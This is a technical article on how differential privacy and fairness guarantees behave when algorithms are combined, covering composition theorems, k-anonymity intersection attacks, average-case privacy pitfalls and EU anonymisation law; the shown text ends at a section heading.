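# Composition of formal guarantees: differential privacy, fairness and the safety of assembled AI systems

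## What the two guarantees promise and how systems are combined

A formal guarantee is a mathematical property that the designer of an algorithm proves for every input, unlike a good result on a test set. Composition here means using several algorithms, decisions or agents together so that their results jointly affect people. Some guarantees compose, which means that when every part of a system has the property, the whole system has it too, perhaps in a weaker but calculable form. Differential privacy (DP), which limits how much a published result can reveal about any one person, composes, but fairness, as computer scientists usually define it for automated decisions, often does not.

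An employer that pays for its staff's health care may see a regularly updated count of how many employees are receiving prenatal care. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, points out that if the count goes up on the day a new employee starts, the employer has probably learned something about her that neither count reveals alone. If whoever compiles the counts adds enough random noise to limit the privacy loss from each to 0.5, as measured by DP, then the simplest composition theorem guarantees that the joint loss from both is at most 1. The compiler can calculate this limit before publishing either count.

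In online advertising, advertisers that are each fair can together produce an unfair result. One advertiser offers jobs, another sells household goods, and each decides fairly whether to bid for a user's attention. The platform has room for one advertisement. Two users are equally qualified for the job, but one is more likely to buy household goods, so the household advertiser bids for her more often. She therefore sees the job advertisement less, even though both advertisers followed their own fairness rules. Dwork and Ilvento (2018) proved in *Fairness Under Composition* that such failures can occur whatever rule the platform uses to choose between competing bids.

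### Differential privacy

The idea goes back to Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, who proposed answering a question about a sensitive database with the true answer plus carefully calibrated random noise. The definition compares what an algorithm does on two neighbouring datasets, meaning datasets that differ only in one person's data. A randomised algorithm $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets $D$ and $D'$ and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

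$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta .$$

When $\delta$ is zero, the two probabilities are within a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$ of each other, because the inequality covers every pair and so still holds when $D$ and $D'$ are swapped. An epsilon of 0.1 lets one person's data raise the probability of an output by up to about 11%, and an epsilon of 1 lets it rise by a factor of up to about 2.7. If epsilon is also zero, the output cannot depend on the data at all, so it is perfectly private but useless. The privacy loss of an output is the logarithm of the ratio of its two probabilities, and epsilon is the upper limit on that loss.

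Delta is a small allowance for exceeding the cap. Steinke gives typical values of about 1 for epsilon and at most one in a million for delta. Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2024), in *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques*, advise a delta much smaller than $1/N$ for a dataset of $N$ people. A delta of $1/N$ would allow a data holder to pick one of the $N$ people at random and publish that person's entire record, even with an epsilon of zero. Keeping the privacy loss below epsilon with probability at least $1-\delta$ is sufficient for $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-DP but not necessary, so the common reading of delta as the probability that the loss exceeds epsilon is safe but not exact.

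The term "neighbouring datasets" has two definitions. Under one convention, one dataset contains a person's record that the other lacks. Under the other, both datasets have the same size and differ in the contents of one record. Changing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so a guarantee with an epsilon of 1 under the first convention yields only an epsilon of 2 under the second. *Big data, differential privacy, and national statistical organisations* (2026) notes this factor of two in its definition for statistical offices. Two vendors who both advertise "epsilon = 1" may therefore be offering different guarantees, and nobody should add their epsilons before converting them to the same convention.

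DP also deliberately excludes some harms. Fioretto and colleagues imagine a smoker, Rick, who takes part in an early study of smoking and cancer. The study finds a link, and Rick's insurer raises his premium. His premium would have risen even if he had stayed out of the study, because its conclusion did not depend on his participation. DP limits only what others can learn from Rick's participation, so they can still apply general findings to him.

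Randomised response, a survey technique that Stanley Warner published in 1965, is a simple example of DP. A researcher asks a sensitive yes-or-no question. The respondent flips a fair coin in private and answers truthfully on tails. On heads she flips again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A person whose true answer is yes reports "yes" with probability $\tfrac12+\tfrac14=\tfrac34$, and a person whose true answer is no reports "yes" with probability $\tfrac14$. The "dataset" here is one person's true answer, and its neighbour is the opposite answer. The ratio of the first person's probability to the second's is 3 for a reported "yes" and $\tfrac13$ for a reported "no", so the procedure satisfies DP with $\varepsilon=\ln 3\approx 1.1$ and $\delta=0$.

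The researcher can still estimate how many people in the group have the property. If 400 of 1,000 respondents report "yes" and $x$ of them truly have the property, then on average $\tfrac34x+\tfrac14(1000-x)=400$, so the estimate is $x=300$. She learns much less about any single respondent. Someone with a 30% prior chance of having the property has a 56% chance after reporting "yes", because one answer can multiply the odds by at most 3. If the researcher repeats the question and the respondent flips fresh coins, the limit rises to 9.

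The technique is still in use. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) describes a working system that measures fairness while protecting records with a version for $k$ possible values. This version keeps the true value with probability $e^{\varepsilon}/(e^{\varepsilon}+k-1)$ and otherwise substitutes one of the others at random. With $\varepsilon=\ln 3$, the probability of keeping the true value is Warner's three quarters for two possible values and three sevenths for five. DP more generally is in use at large technology companies and the US Census Bureau, according to NIST, the US standards institute. NIST also warns that a vendor may promise its software makes re-identification impossible. To help buyers judge such promises, it published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025).

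### Individual and group fairness

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, start from the principle that a classifier should treat similar people similarly. A classifier, in their sense, is an algorithm that assigns each person $x$ a probability distribution $M(x)$ over outcomes, such as a 70% chance of a loan offer, and then draws the outcome from it. Individual fairness is the requirement that, for every two people $x$ and $y$,

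$$D\big(M(x),M(y)\big)\;\le\; d(x,y).$$

On the right stands the similarity metric, a distance between people that is specific to the task and caps how differently the classifier may treat them. On the left stands a distance between distributions, usually the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

$$D_{\mathrm{tv}}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_a |P(a)-Q(a)| .$$

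If one applicant has a 50% chance of approval, 30% of further review and 20% of refusal, and another has 40%, 30% and 30%, the distance between the two sets of probabilities is 0.1. With only two outcomes, the distance is the difference between the applicants' chances of approval. So if the metric places two loan applicants 0.1 apart and one has a 70% chance of approval, the other's chance must be between 60% and 80%. The definition needs randomised decisions because a rigid cut-off score would give nearly identical applicants on either side of it chances of 100% and 0%, which fails this test.

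Treating everybody alike always satisfies the inequality. To get a useful classifier, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues let the business state its losses for each possible decision, then use linear programming to find the fair classifier with the lowest expected loss. Lenders using the same measure of creditworthiness can still end up with different classifiers, since one may seek out people with good credit and another people with poor credit. The weak point of the approach is the source of the metric. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues picture a regulator imposing it or a civil rights organisation proposing it, in public and open to revision, and concede that justifying access to such a metric is among the hardest parts of their framework.

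Group fairness avoids the metric. It is a requirement that outcome rates be equal across groups, often among equally qualified people. Ritov, Sun and Zhao (2017), in *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning*, found one form that covers many of the competing definitions. An outcome $X$ satisfies conditional parity with respect to a protected attribute $A$, such as sex, given permitted grounds $Z$, such as qualification, if

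$$\Pr[X=x\mid A=a,\,Z=z]=\Pr[X=x\mid A=a',\,Z=z]$$

for all groups $a$ and $a'$, all outcomes $x$ and all values $z$. With no $Z$ at all, this is demographic parity: equal rates for everyone. If $Z$ is the true outcome that a classifier tries to predict, it becomes equalised odds. Equal opportunity applies the condition only to people whose true outcome is the favourable one, for instance borrowers who would repay.

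The result of a conditional parity test depends on the choice of $Z$. In 1973 the graduate division of the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44% of its male applicants and 35% of its female ones. Within departments, as Ritov and colleagues recount, the comparison showed a small bias in favour of women, who had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. An unscrupulous choice of $Z$ can also hide discrimination. In a segregated city, a rule that lists the postcode among the permitted grounds can satisfy conditional parity while sorting people by race. Averages can also conceal bad treatment. For example, a firm could invite equal shares of two groups to interview but pick the weakest candidates from one of them. Even so, an auditor can measure group rates from ordinary records, whereas a test that relies on a similarity metric cannot be run until that metric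 exists.

### The same inequality twice

DP and individual fairness both require that similar inputs get similar output distributions. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues show that the definition of DP with $\delta=0$ is a special case of the fairness inequality. In this case, the "individuals" are whole databases, and the distance between two databases is $\epsilon$ times the number of records present in one but not the other. The gap between output distributions is the largest logarithm of a probability ratio, in either direction, instead of total variation.

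Both guarantees, like conditional parity, also hold under post-processing, which is any further computation on an output that does not use the original data again. They sometimes behave alike when systems are combined, too. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) notes that when fair classifiers judge the same people repeatedly for the same task, unfairness grows gradually, much as privacy loss does. But fairness fails in the example of the two advertisers. The switch from probability ratios to total variation cannot explain this failure, because the two users were equally qualified for the job and should have had identical chances of seeing the advertisement, so any gap between their chances is a violation under either measure.

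### Five ways to combine systems

Whether a guarantee still holds for an assembled system depends heavily on how the parts are combined. Most of what follows concerns five arrangements, and a real system may contain several of them.

- Several outputs go out together, like the two prenatal-care counts. An observer sees all of them and may compare them. In adaptive composition, an analyst also chooses later questions in the light of earlier answers.
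- One step feeds another. A company hires a team and later promotes its best performer. This is not post-processing, because the second step looks at the people again, and it sees only those whom the first step let through. How well someone does at the second step can depend on who else is on the team.
- A logical rule joins separate decisions. A student may care only about admission to at least one college, which is an OR; if college $i$ admits her with probability $p_i$, independently of the others, her chance is $1-\prod_i(1-p_i)$. She may also need both a place and enough financial aid to take it up, which is an AND. Dwork and Ilvento stress that someone must first decide which of these outcomes is the one that ought to be fair.
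- Several tasks compete for one slot, as the advertisers did. Each person gets a positive outcome from at most one task, and each task has its own view of who is similar to whom.
- A selector must choose a fixed number of people. If a university has exactly $n$ places, one applicant's admission lowers the chances of the rest. Order can matter as well: an employer who interviews until the post is filled never meets the late applicants, and people with friends at the firm tend to hear of the vacancy first.

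### Why anyone wants to certify the parts

Someone who could see an entire system could test it as a whole without examining its parts, but in practice few people can. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, studied automated hiring, where an employer may combine one vendor's résumé parser with another's ranking algorithm and then set its own cut-off score. The employer is legally liable but cannot inspect the vendors' algorithms, and the vendors see little of how their products perform once installed. Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that no single party could see enough to audit the combined system, even if all of them cooperated fully. Their argument rests on a review of literature and regulation, not an audit of a live system. They cite New York City's Local Law 144, which requires employers to commission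 yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools, although vendors may decline to take part on trade-secret grounds. Researchers found that only 5% of employers had posted the required reports.

Testing the whole pipeline has drawbacks even for those who can do it. Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan observe that a failed test gives little guidance on how to design any one component, and that a passed test covers only the design that was tested, so changing a single stage calls for a new test. Employers, for example, change their pay policies whenever the market moves, and a manager who sets pay may not know that software screened the résumés.

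A composable guarantee removes most of this trouble. Each builder certifies one part and reports a number, and whoever assembles the system combines the numbers without seeing anyone's code. Steinke counts this among the main strengths of DP because engineers can build complex private systems from simple private parts, and organisations that hold data on the same people need not coordinate to protect against an attacker who combines their releases. The protection still weakens with each release, but at a known rate.

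Dwork and Ilvento conclude that testing components separately cannot establish whether a system is fair, since even unfair-looking parts can form a fair whole. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) concludes from this that an analysis of bias has to cover the entire system, including the people and procedures around the software. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) reports that when an upstream model satisfies certain notions of fairness, developers who build on it face different trade-offs between performance and fairness, even if they use another definition of fairness. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) finds that, where several AI systems deal with the same users, researchers have studied in detail how DP losses accumulate but understand little about how fairness guarantees combine.

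## Choosing a privacy definition that survives several releases

Privacy guarantees compose only under some definitions of privacy. Several definitions that seem reasonable for a single release fail once an observer combines two.

The simplest failure is the differencing attack, in which an observer recovers one person's data by subtracting one published figure from another, as with the two prenatal-care counts. In an example from *Why Privacy Needs Composition* (Steinke and Ullman, 2020), an insurer tells an employer that 416 of its staff have claimed for a certain condition, then reports 417 the next day, after a new employee has joined. The insurer could have defended each count separately, because an employer who doesn't know how many of the other employees have the condition learns very little about any one of them from the number 417. But that defence fails once the employer has also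 seen the earlier count of 416.

Averages leak in the same way. In an example from Fioretto and colleagues, a firm with 25 employees announces an average salary of \$500,000, hires one more person and then announces \$505,000. The newcomer must earn $26\times 505{,}000-25\times 500{,}000$, or \$630,000.

Adding random noise to each answer blocks the subtraction. If the insurer publishes 420 and then 415, the employer cannot tell whether the new employee made any difference. But an employer who is allowed to repeat the question can average the noise away. The insurer can prevent this by storing its answer and reusing it, but an attacker can also ask many different, randomly chosen questions and solve the resulting equations. Steinke and Ullman's rule of thumb is that an attack is probably possible once the released values far outnumber the people. Each answer therefore needs more noise as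 the number of questions grows, and a data holder needs a privacy definition that lets it calculate how much.

### k-anonymity and the intersection attack

Many data holders publish whole records with the names removed. Fioretto and colleagues recount how Latanya Sweeney showed in 1997 how little this protects people. A Massachusetts agency had released state employees' health records that included sex, postcode and date of birth. Sweeney bought Cambridge's voter records for \$20. Six people there shared Governor William Weld's date of birth. Three of them were men, and only one of those men lived in his postcode, so she could pick out his medical records.

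Pierangela Samarati and Sweeney proposed k-anonymity in 1998 to stop such matching. A table is k-anonymous if every record has the same quasi-identifier values as at least $k-1$ others. Quasi-identifiers are attributes, such as age and postcode, that an outsider could look up elsewhere. The data holder makes them coarser until each group of matching records is large enough. For example, an age of 28 becomes "under 30" and the postcode 13012 becomes 130\*\*. Sensitive attributes, such as diagnosis, stay exact.

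Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy*, imagine two hospitals in the same city that each publish such a table. Alice's employer knows that she is 28, lives in postcode 13012 and recently visited both hospitals. He can find her group in each table:

| | First hospital ($k=4$) | Second hospital ($k=6$) |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's group | Postcode 130\*\*, under 30 | Postcode 130\*\*, under 35 |
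| Diagnoses in the group | AIDS, heart disease, viral infection (two patients) | AIDS, flu, tuberculosis (two patients), cancer (two patients) |

Only AIDS appears in both lists, so the employer learns Alice's diagnosis. Both hospitals followed the rule, and neither could have found the problem by checking its own table. Ganta and colleagues call this an intersection attack. It works whenever the tables give exact sensitive values and the attacker can tell which group a person belongs to.

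The first hospital's table also has a weakness that needs no second table. All four of its patients in their thirties have cancer, so anyone who knows that a man of 35 is in the table knows his diagnosis. Two later schemes address this problem. One of them, l-diversity, requires variety within each group. In the version that Ganta and colleagues tested, if $p(s)$ is the share of a group with sensitive value $s$, then

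$$-\sum_s p(s)\log p(s)\;\ge\;\log \ell .$$

A group with $\ell$ equally common diagnoses barely meets this condition. The condition would not have protected Alice, because both of her groups satisfy it for $\ell=2$ but have only one diagnosis in common. The other scheme, t-closeness, requires the mix of sensitive values in each group to be within a distance $t$ of the mix in the whole table.

Ganta and colleagues tested the attack on two census databases, Adult with 30,162 people and IPUMS with 70,187. From each they drew two samples that shared 5,000 people and anonymised the samples independently, with occupation as the sensitive attribute. At $k=5$ the attack revealed the exact occupation of about 12% of the shared people in Adult and about 60% in IPUMS. It narrowed the possibilities to four occupations or fewer for more than 60% in Adult and around 95% in IPUMS. One plausible reason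 for the gap is that IPUMS has 247 occupations and Adult only 14, since two groups are less likely to share an occupation by chance when there are many of them.

The schemes with extra conditions protected people better but still allowed what Ganta and colleagues call "considerable breach". They also made the data much coarser. In IPUMS with $k=10$, the average group had 45 people under k-anonymity alone, close to 450 with $\ell=5$ and close to 1,300 with $t=0.4$. The exposure figures apply only to people the attacker knows are in both tables. The experiment also favoured the attacker in one respect, because both samples came from one database and so recorded each person's occupation identically. Two real hospitals might record the same illness differently.

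Ganta and colleagues do not regard their results as exposing a flaw in these schemes, because nobody designed them for independent releases. That is a fair defence of the designers, but it does not help a hospital that cannot know who else will publish data on its patients. Some variants account for earlier releases, but only those the publisher knows about. k-anonymity has nevertheless stayed in official use. According to *Utilization of anonymization techniques to create an external control arm*, a 2023 clinical-data project, the Finnish health data authority Findata requires it with $k=5$. The project considered a variant that accounts for multiple publications, but chose another because it made data quality easier to control.

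### Privacy that holds only on average

If these failures come from publishing exact values, a probabilistic definition might repair them. An observer is usually unsure about much of the data, and that uncertainty can partly replace added noise. *Differential privacy with partial knowledge* (2019) describes a referendum in which an attacker already knows 99% of the votes. If the other 1% amounts to 100,000 votes, the exact result still does not show how any particular person voted. Average-case versions of DP build on this idea by assuming that the data come from some probability distribution and limiting the privacy loss for typical data from that distribution, instead of for every possible dataset.

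Steinke and Ullman (2020) object in *The Pitfalls of Average-Case Differential Privacy* that such an assumption is really about what the observer knows. Suppose a dataset has $d$ features and one secret label for each of $n$ people, all of them random values of $+1$ or $-1$. An analyst chooses a weight of $+1$ or $-1$ for each feature. The query multiplies each person's features by these weights and by her label, then adds up the results for everyone. If the weights are unrelated to the data, one person typically changes the answer by about $\sqrt d$, so noise of roughly that size seems sufficient. But an attacker who knows one person's features can use them as the weights. That person then contributes $+d$ or $-d$, depending on her label, while everyone else contributes random variation of about $\sqrt{nd}$. If there are far more features than people, the answer reveals her label, even though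 the data are as random as the definition assumed.

Earlier releases can supply such knowledge. In *Why Privacy Needs Composition*, Steinke and Ullman construct two algorithms that are each private on average but reveal everything when run in sequence. The data $x$ consist of one random value, $+1$ or $-1$, for each of $n$ people. Take $n=10{,}000$ and a constant $a=0.1$.

1. The algorithm $M_1$ is randomised response. For each person it outputs the true value with probability $(1+a)/2$, here 55%, and the opposite value otherwise. It satisfies ordinary DP, with an epsilon of $\ln\frac{1+a}{1-a}\approx 0.2$.
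2. The algorithm $M_2$ takes a list $v$ of guesses from the user and computes its correlation with the data, $\frac1n\sum_i x_iv_i$. If the correlation is below $a/2$, it returns nothing. Otherwise it returns the whole dataset. Here the user needs to guess at least 5,250 of the 10,000 values correctly.
3. A user who knows nothing about the data gets about 5,000 right, with a standard deviation of 50. Reaching 5,250 would take a deviation of five standard deviations, which has a probability of about 3 in 10 million. For random data, $M_2$ therefore almost never reveals anything.
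4. The user now runs $M_1$ and submits its output $y$ as the guesses. About 5,500 of them are correct, far above the threshold, so $M_2$ almost certainly returns the whole dataset.

The promise about $M_2$ was an average over datasets in which every value is equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$, and it held for any guess the user made. Once the user has seen $y$, each person's value matches the corresponding entry of $y$ with probability 55%. This is a small shift for one person, but over 10,000 people it moves nearly all the probability onto datasets that correlate with $y$ strongly enough to trigger the release, so the original average no longer applies. Steinke and Ullman admit that $M_2$ is contrived. They use it to represent any algorithm that works well on most inputs but fails completely on a few, since an earlier output can lead an attacker to those inputs.

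A data holder can repair an average-case definition by keeping track of what the observer has learned. Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas (2026) do this in *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* for a service that answers queries with a machine-learning model. PAC (probably approximately correct) privacy limits the mutual information between the secret data and the outputs, which measures how much an observer learns about the data from the outputs on average. In their system, the data holder draws the training set at random from 128 candidates, so it knows the starting distribution exactly. After each answer, it uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that a perfectly informed observer would assign to each candidate, and uses these probabilities to set the noise for the next answer. Zhu and colleagues prove that the total information leaked is then at most the sum of the limits for each answer, even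 if an attacker chooses the queries.

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the system classified 87.79% of images correctly. After a million queries, an attacker trying to tell whether a given image was in the training set would be right at most 51.08% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The proof assumes that the attacker has no other access to the secret data, so the data holder can account for its own answers, but the guarantee does not cover a leak or a separate publication based on the same training set.

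### Why differential privacy avoids both failures

DP makes no assumption about how likely any dataset is, so its inequality must hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets. $M_2$ violates it. For any list of guesses, there are two datasets that differ in one person's value and lie on opposite sides of the threshold. $M_2$ always returns the data on one and never on the other, so no epsilon can bound the ratio of the two probabilities.

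Algorithms that satisfy DP can safely be run one after another. An earlier output may change which datasets are likely, but the later algorithm's guarantee holds for every dataset, provided that the algorithm satisfies DP for every earlier output it might receive. The combined privacy loss is then limited, and the simplest limit is the sum of the epsilons.

The same reasoning extends the protection to observers with outside knowledge, as Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008) show in *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy*. They describe an observer by a prior belief, which gives a probability to every possible dataset and can include anything she has read elsewhere. She updates this belief by Bayes' rule after seeing an output. They compare her updated belief with the one she would have reached from the same output if the algorithm had run with Alice's record replaced by a fixed default.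 When the privacy parameters are $\varepsilon$ and $\delta=0$, the total variation distance between the two updated beliefs is at most $e^{\varepsilon}-1$. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, using Alice's data changes the probability the observer gives to any statement about the dataset by at most about 0.11.

The proof works for any prior because Bayes' rule multiplies the same prior by the probability of the output in both cases, and DP limits how far those probabilities can differ. With a positive delta, the result is meaningful if delta is smaller than about $\varepsilon^2/n$ for a dataset of $n$ people. Kasiviswanathan and Smith also show that limiting total variation between the outputs, instead of probability ratios, would not be enough. A limit of $1/n$ would allow the disclosure of one random person's full record, as a delta of $1/n$ does.

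If the second hospital had published differentially private counts instead of its table, Alice's employer could still have combined them with the first hospital's exact records. The guarantee would have limited how much more he could learn from the second hospital's use of her data, whatever the first hospital had published, but it could not have undone any exposure from the first table.

This protection reduces accuracy because the noise needed to cover improbable datasets can be large. Steinke and Ullman recommend using assumptions about the data to predict accuracy but not to guarantee privacy. A wrong assumption then leads to a poor estimate, which the data holder can correct later, rather than a disclosure, which it cannot take back. They accept that average-case definitions may suit particular applications.

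### Post-processing and the legal test of anonymity

The proof that DP survives post-processing is short. The claim is that if $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private and $g$ is any function that does not use the original data, then $g(M(D))$ is also $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private. For a fixed function $g$ and a set $S$ of final results, let $T$ be the set of outputs of $M$ that $g$ turns into a member of $S$. Then

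$$\Pr[g(M(D))\in S]=\Pr[M(D)\in T]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D')\in T]+\delta=e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[g(M(D'))\in S]+\delta .$$

If $g$ is randomized, the inequality holds for each possible outcome of its random choices, and so also on average. A statistical office can therefore round noisy counts and replace negative ones with zero without weakening the privacy guarantee. If it goes back to the original records to decide which counts look wrong, it is making a new release and must account for it.

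A definition can be closed under post-processing and still not compose. *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out* (Cohen and Nissim, 2019) gives an example, a mathematical definition based on a phrase in the EU's data protection law. An attacker sees a release about $n$ randomly sampled people and writes a description that should fit exactly one of them. The attacker can succeed by luck, since "born on 15 March" fits exactly one person in a random group of 365 about 37% of the time. Cohen and Nissim therefore call a release secure if it does not help attackers succeed with descriptions so specific that they would almost never succeed by luck.

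Under this definition, a secure release stays secure after any further calculation on it, but a second release can make it insecure. For example, one algorithm might publish a secret key extracted from part of the data, while another publishes one person's record encrypted with that key. Each output is secure by itself, but together they reveal the record. This can also happen with ordinary statistics. A single exact count is secure, but if the number of counts grows even slightly faster than the logarithm of $n$, they can let an attacker single someone out almost every time. Cohen and Nissim prove that DP always satisfies their definition and that k-anonymity can fail it even with one table. In 2014, EU advisers had concluded that k-anonymity removes the risk of singling out and had been less certain about DP.

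In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) published a draft update of that advice, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, for consultation. Under the draft, whether data are anonymous depends partly on what additional information others are reasonably likely to obtain. Data can therefore become personal again as more information becomes available or techniques improve, so the EDPB advises anyone holding anonymised data to reassess them periodically. By this test, one hospital's table could stop being anonymous because another hospital published its own.

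The review *Anonymization* attributes the mismatch between the law and differential privacy (DP) to the fact that the law assesses the data, and often their context, while DP assesses the algorithm that produced them. An epsilon proven for a past release does not need revising when someone else publishes new data, but it covers only that release. A data holder who publishes again from the same records must therefore calculate a new total epsilon.

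## Adding up the privacy loss of many releases

Suppose a data holder publishes 100 statistics about the same people. Each release has an epsilon of 0.1 and a delta of zero, and the data holder will accept a delta of one in a million for all 100 together. The total epsilon is 10, 6.3, 5.8 or 4.8, depending on the method used to calculate it. All four are correct upper limits for the same releases, but an epsilon of 10 allows one person's data to make an output about 22,000 times more likely, while an epsilon of 4.8 allows a factor of only about 120. A data holder who relies on the limit of 10 will add more noise than necessary or stop publishing too soon.

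### Why the epsilons add

Let $M_1,\dots,M_k$ be the algorithms behind the releases, with parameters $\varepsilon_1,\dots,\varepsilon_k$, and suppose that each makes its random choices independently of the others. The probability of a whole list of outputs $y=(y_1,\dots,y_k)$ is then the product of the separate probabilities. For neighbouring datasets $D$ and $D'$,

$$\frac{\Pr[M(D)=y]}{\Pr[M(D')=y]}=\prod_{j=1}^{k}\frac{\Pr[M_j(D)=y_j]}{\Pr[M_j(D')=y_j]}\;\le\;\prod_{j=1}^{k}e^{\varepsilon_j}=e^{\varepsilon_1+\dots+\varepsilon_k}.$$

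This rule, basic composition, gives a total epsilon of 100 × 0.1 = 10 for the example. If the releases have positive deltas, those add up too. The argument also covers adaptive composition, where each algorithm can depend on earlier outputs. Each factor is then the probability of an output given the earlier ones, and each algorithm must satisfy its epsilon guarantee whatever those outputs were.

Writing a joint probability as a product requires independent random choices. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2013) presents this requirement as a rule of a game. In each round, an attacker picks a differentially private algorithm and two neighbouring datasets, such as one with Alice's record and one without it, and sees the algorithm's output on one of them. The attacker must work out whether the outputs come from the datasets with Alice or from those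 without her, and may use everything seen so far to plan the next round. Every algorithm must draw fresh random numbers, but people's records may be correlated in any way, because DP compares two fixed datasets.

Basic composition can fail when two releases share randomness. Let $s$ be a secret bit and $R$ a uniformly random bit. The first release is $R$, and the second is $s \oplus R$ ("XOR"), which is 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. $R$ does not depend on $s$, and $s \oplus R$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever $s$ is. Each release therefore has an epsilon of zero, and basic composition would give a total of zero. But the two releases always match if $s=0$ and never match if $s=1$, so anyone who sees both can work out $s$, and no finite epsilon bounds the ratio of probabilities. The pair also fails the condition for adaptive composition, because for any fixed value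 of $R$ the second release reveals $s$.

Ordinary software can have the same fault if it restarts its random number generator from the same seed. The insurer in the earlier example, with true counts of 416 and 417, might draw a noise value of 4 on both days and publish 420 and 421. Either figure would be safe alone, but their difference shows that the new employee has made a claim. An auditor who adds up epsilons also needs to check where the random numbers come from.

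### The worst output is rare

When delta is zero, no general rule can improve on adding the epsilons. Steinke shows this with Laplace noise, a common choice for counts. Its density at $z$ is $\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}e^{-\varepsilon|z|}$, which falls by a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$ with every unit of distance from zero. One person changes a count by at most 1, so one person's data can change the probability of any output by at most that factor. If Alice's record raises all 100 counts by 1, and every published value is above the true count that includes her, then each value is exactly $e^{0.1}$ times as likely with her record as without it, and all 100 together are $e^{10}$ times as likely.

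When Alice is in the data, this happens only if all 100 noise values are positive. Each is positive half the time, so the probability is $2^{-100}$, or about 8 in $10^{31}$. In a typical run, some outputs are evidence that Alice is in the data and others are evidence that she isn't, and much of this evidence cancels out.

The total privacy loss is the sum of the 100 separate losses, so it behaves like a random walk. For an algorithm with an epsilon of $\varepsilon$ and a delta of zero, each loss lies between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. Steinke proves that its mean is at most $\varepsilon^2/2$. The mean is so small because the probabilities of all outputs add up to 1 on both datasets, so any output that is more likely on one dataset must be offset by others that are less likely on it. The variance of each loss is at most $\varepsilon^2$.

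For the 100 releases, the total loss therefore averages at most 0.5, with a standard deviation of at most 1. A loss of 10 would lie at least nine standard deviations above the average. The average grows in proportion to the number of releases $k$, but the standard deviation grows only in proportion to $\sqrt k$. When the epsilons are small, the standard deviation is larger than the average. A data holder who accepts a small delta can ignore the extreme outputs, and the total epsilon then grows roughly with the square root of the number of releases.

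The privacy loss distribution describes all possible losses and their probabilities for a given pair of datasets. It determines the smallest valid delta for every epsilon. If $Z$ is the total loss, then for that pair

$$\delta(\varepsilon)=\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,1-e^{\varepsilon-Z})\big].$$

The share of a loss's probability that counts toward $\delta$ rises from almost none when the loss is just above $\varepsilon$ to nearly all when it is very large. The losses of independent releases add, so the distribution of their total is the convolution of the separate distributions, as with the sum of two dice. Basic composition uses only the range of each distribution, as *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (Sarwate, Calmon and colleagues, 2025) points out, and better methods use more of the distribution.

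### Advanced composition and concentrated DP

Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan published the advanced composition theorem in 2010. If $k$ algorithms each satisfy $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-DP, then for any extra allowance $\delta'>0$ they jointly satisfy $(\varepsilon',k\delta+\delta')$-DP, where

$$\varepsilon'=\varepsilon\sqrt{2k\ln(1/\delta')}+k\varepsilon(e^{\varepsilon}-1).$$

In the example, the first term is $0.1\times\sqrt{200\times 13.8}\approx 5.26$ and the second is about 1.05, for a total of 6.31. With these settings, plain addition gives a smaller total than the formula for up to 34 releases, and a data holder may use whichever figure is lower.

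The deltas also add up. If each of the 100 releases had a delta of one in a million, the total would be at least one in ten thousand. To keep the total at one in a million, each release would need a delta below one in 100 million.

Concentrated DP gives a tighter total by replacing epsilon and delta with a single parameter, $\rho$ (rho), during the calculation. An algorithm satisfies it if, for all neighbouring datasets and every $t\ge 0$,

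$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{tZ}\big]\le e^{t(t+1)\rho}.$$

The right-hand side is the exact value for a loss that follows a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, with mean $\rho$ and variance $2\rho$. The definition thus limits large losses as though they came from that curve. The calculation for the 100 releases has three steps:

1. Convert each release. An algorithm with an epsilon of $\varepsilon$ and a delta of zero has a $\rho$ of at most $\varepsilon^2/2$, here 0.005.
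2. Add the results. For independent releases, the expectation of the product of the terms $e^{tZ_j}$ is the product of their expectations, so the exponents add and the total $\rho$ is 0.5.
3. Convert back. The total epsilon is $\rho+2\sqrt{\rho\ln(1/\delta)}$, or $0.5+5.26=5.76$.

The square-root term is the same as in the standard formula, and the gain comes from roughly halving the other term. Step 3 uses a simple bound on the probability of large losses. Steinke also proves a sharper conversion, which lowers the total to about 5.2.

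A system designer can start with a target epsilon and calculate the noise required. Suppose 100 counts must have a total epsilon of 1, again with a delta of one in a million. Basic composition requires Laplace noise with a standard deviation of about 141 on every count. Under concentrated DP, the total $\rho$ can be about 0.0175, so Laplace noise with a standard deviation of 76 is enough. With Gaussian noise, the standard deviation can be 54, because its $\rho$ is half as large for the same variance.

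Rényi DP is closely related but uses a separate bound for each $t$ instead of one $\rho$ for all of them. It retains more detail about the loss distribution, but the data holder has to keep track of a curve instead of a single number.

### What an attacker can tell

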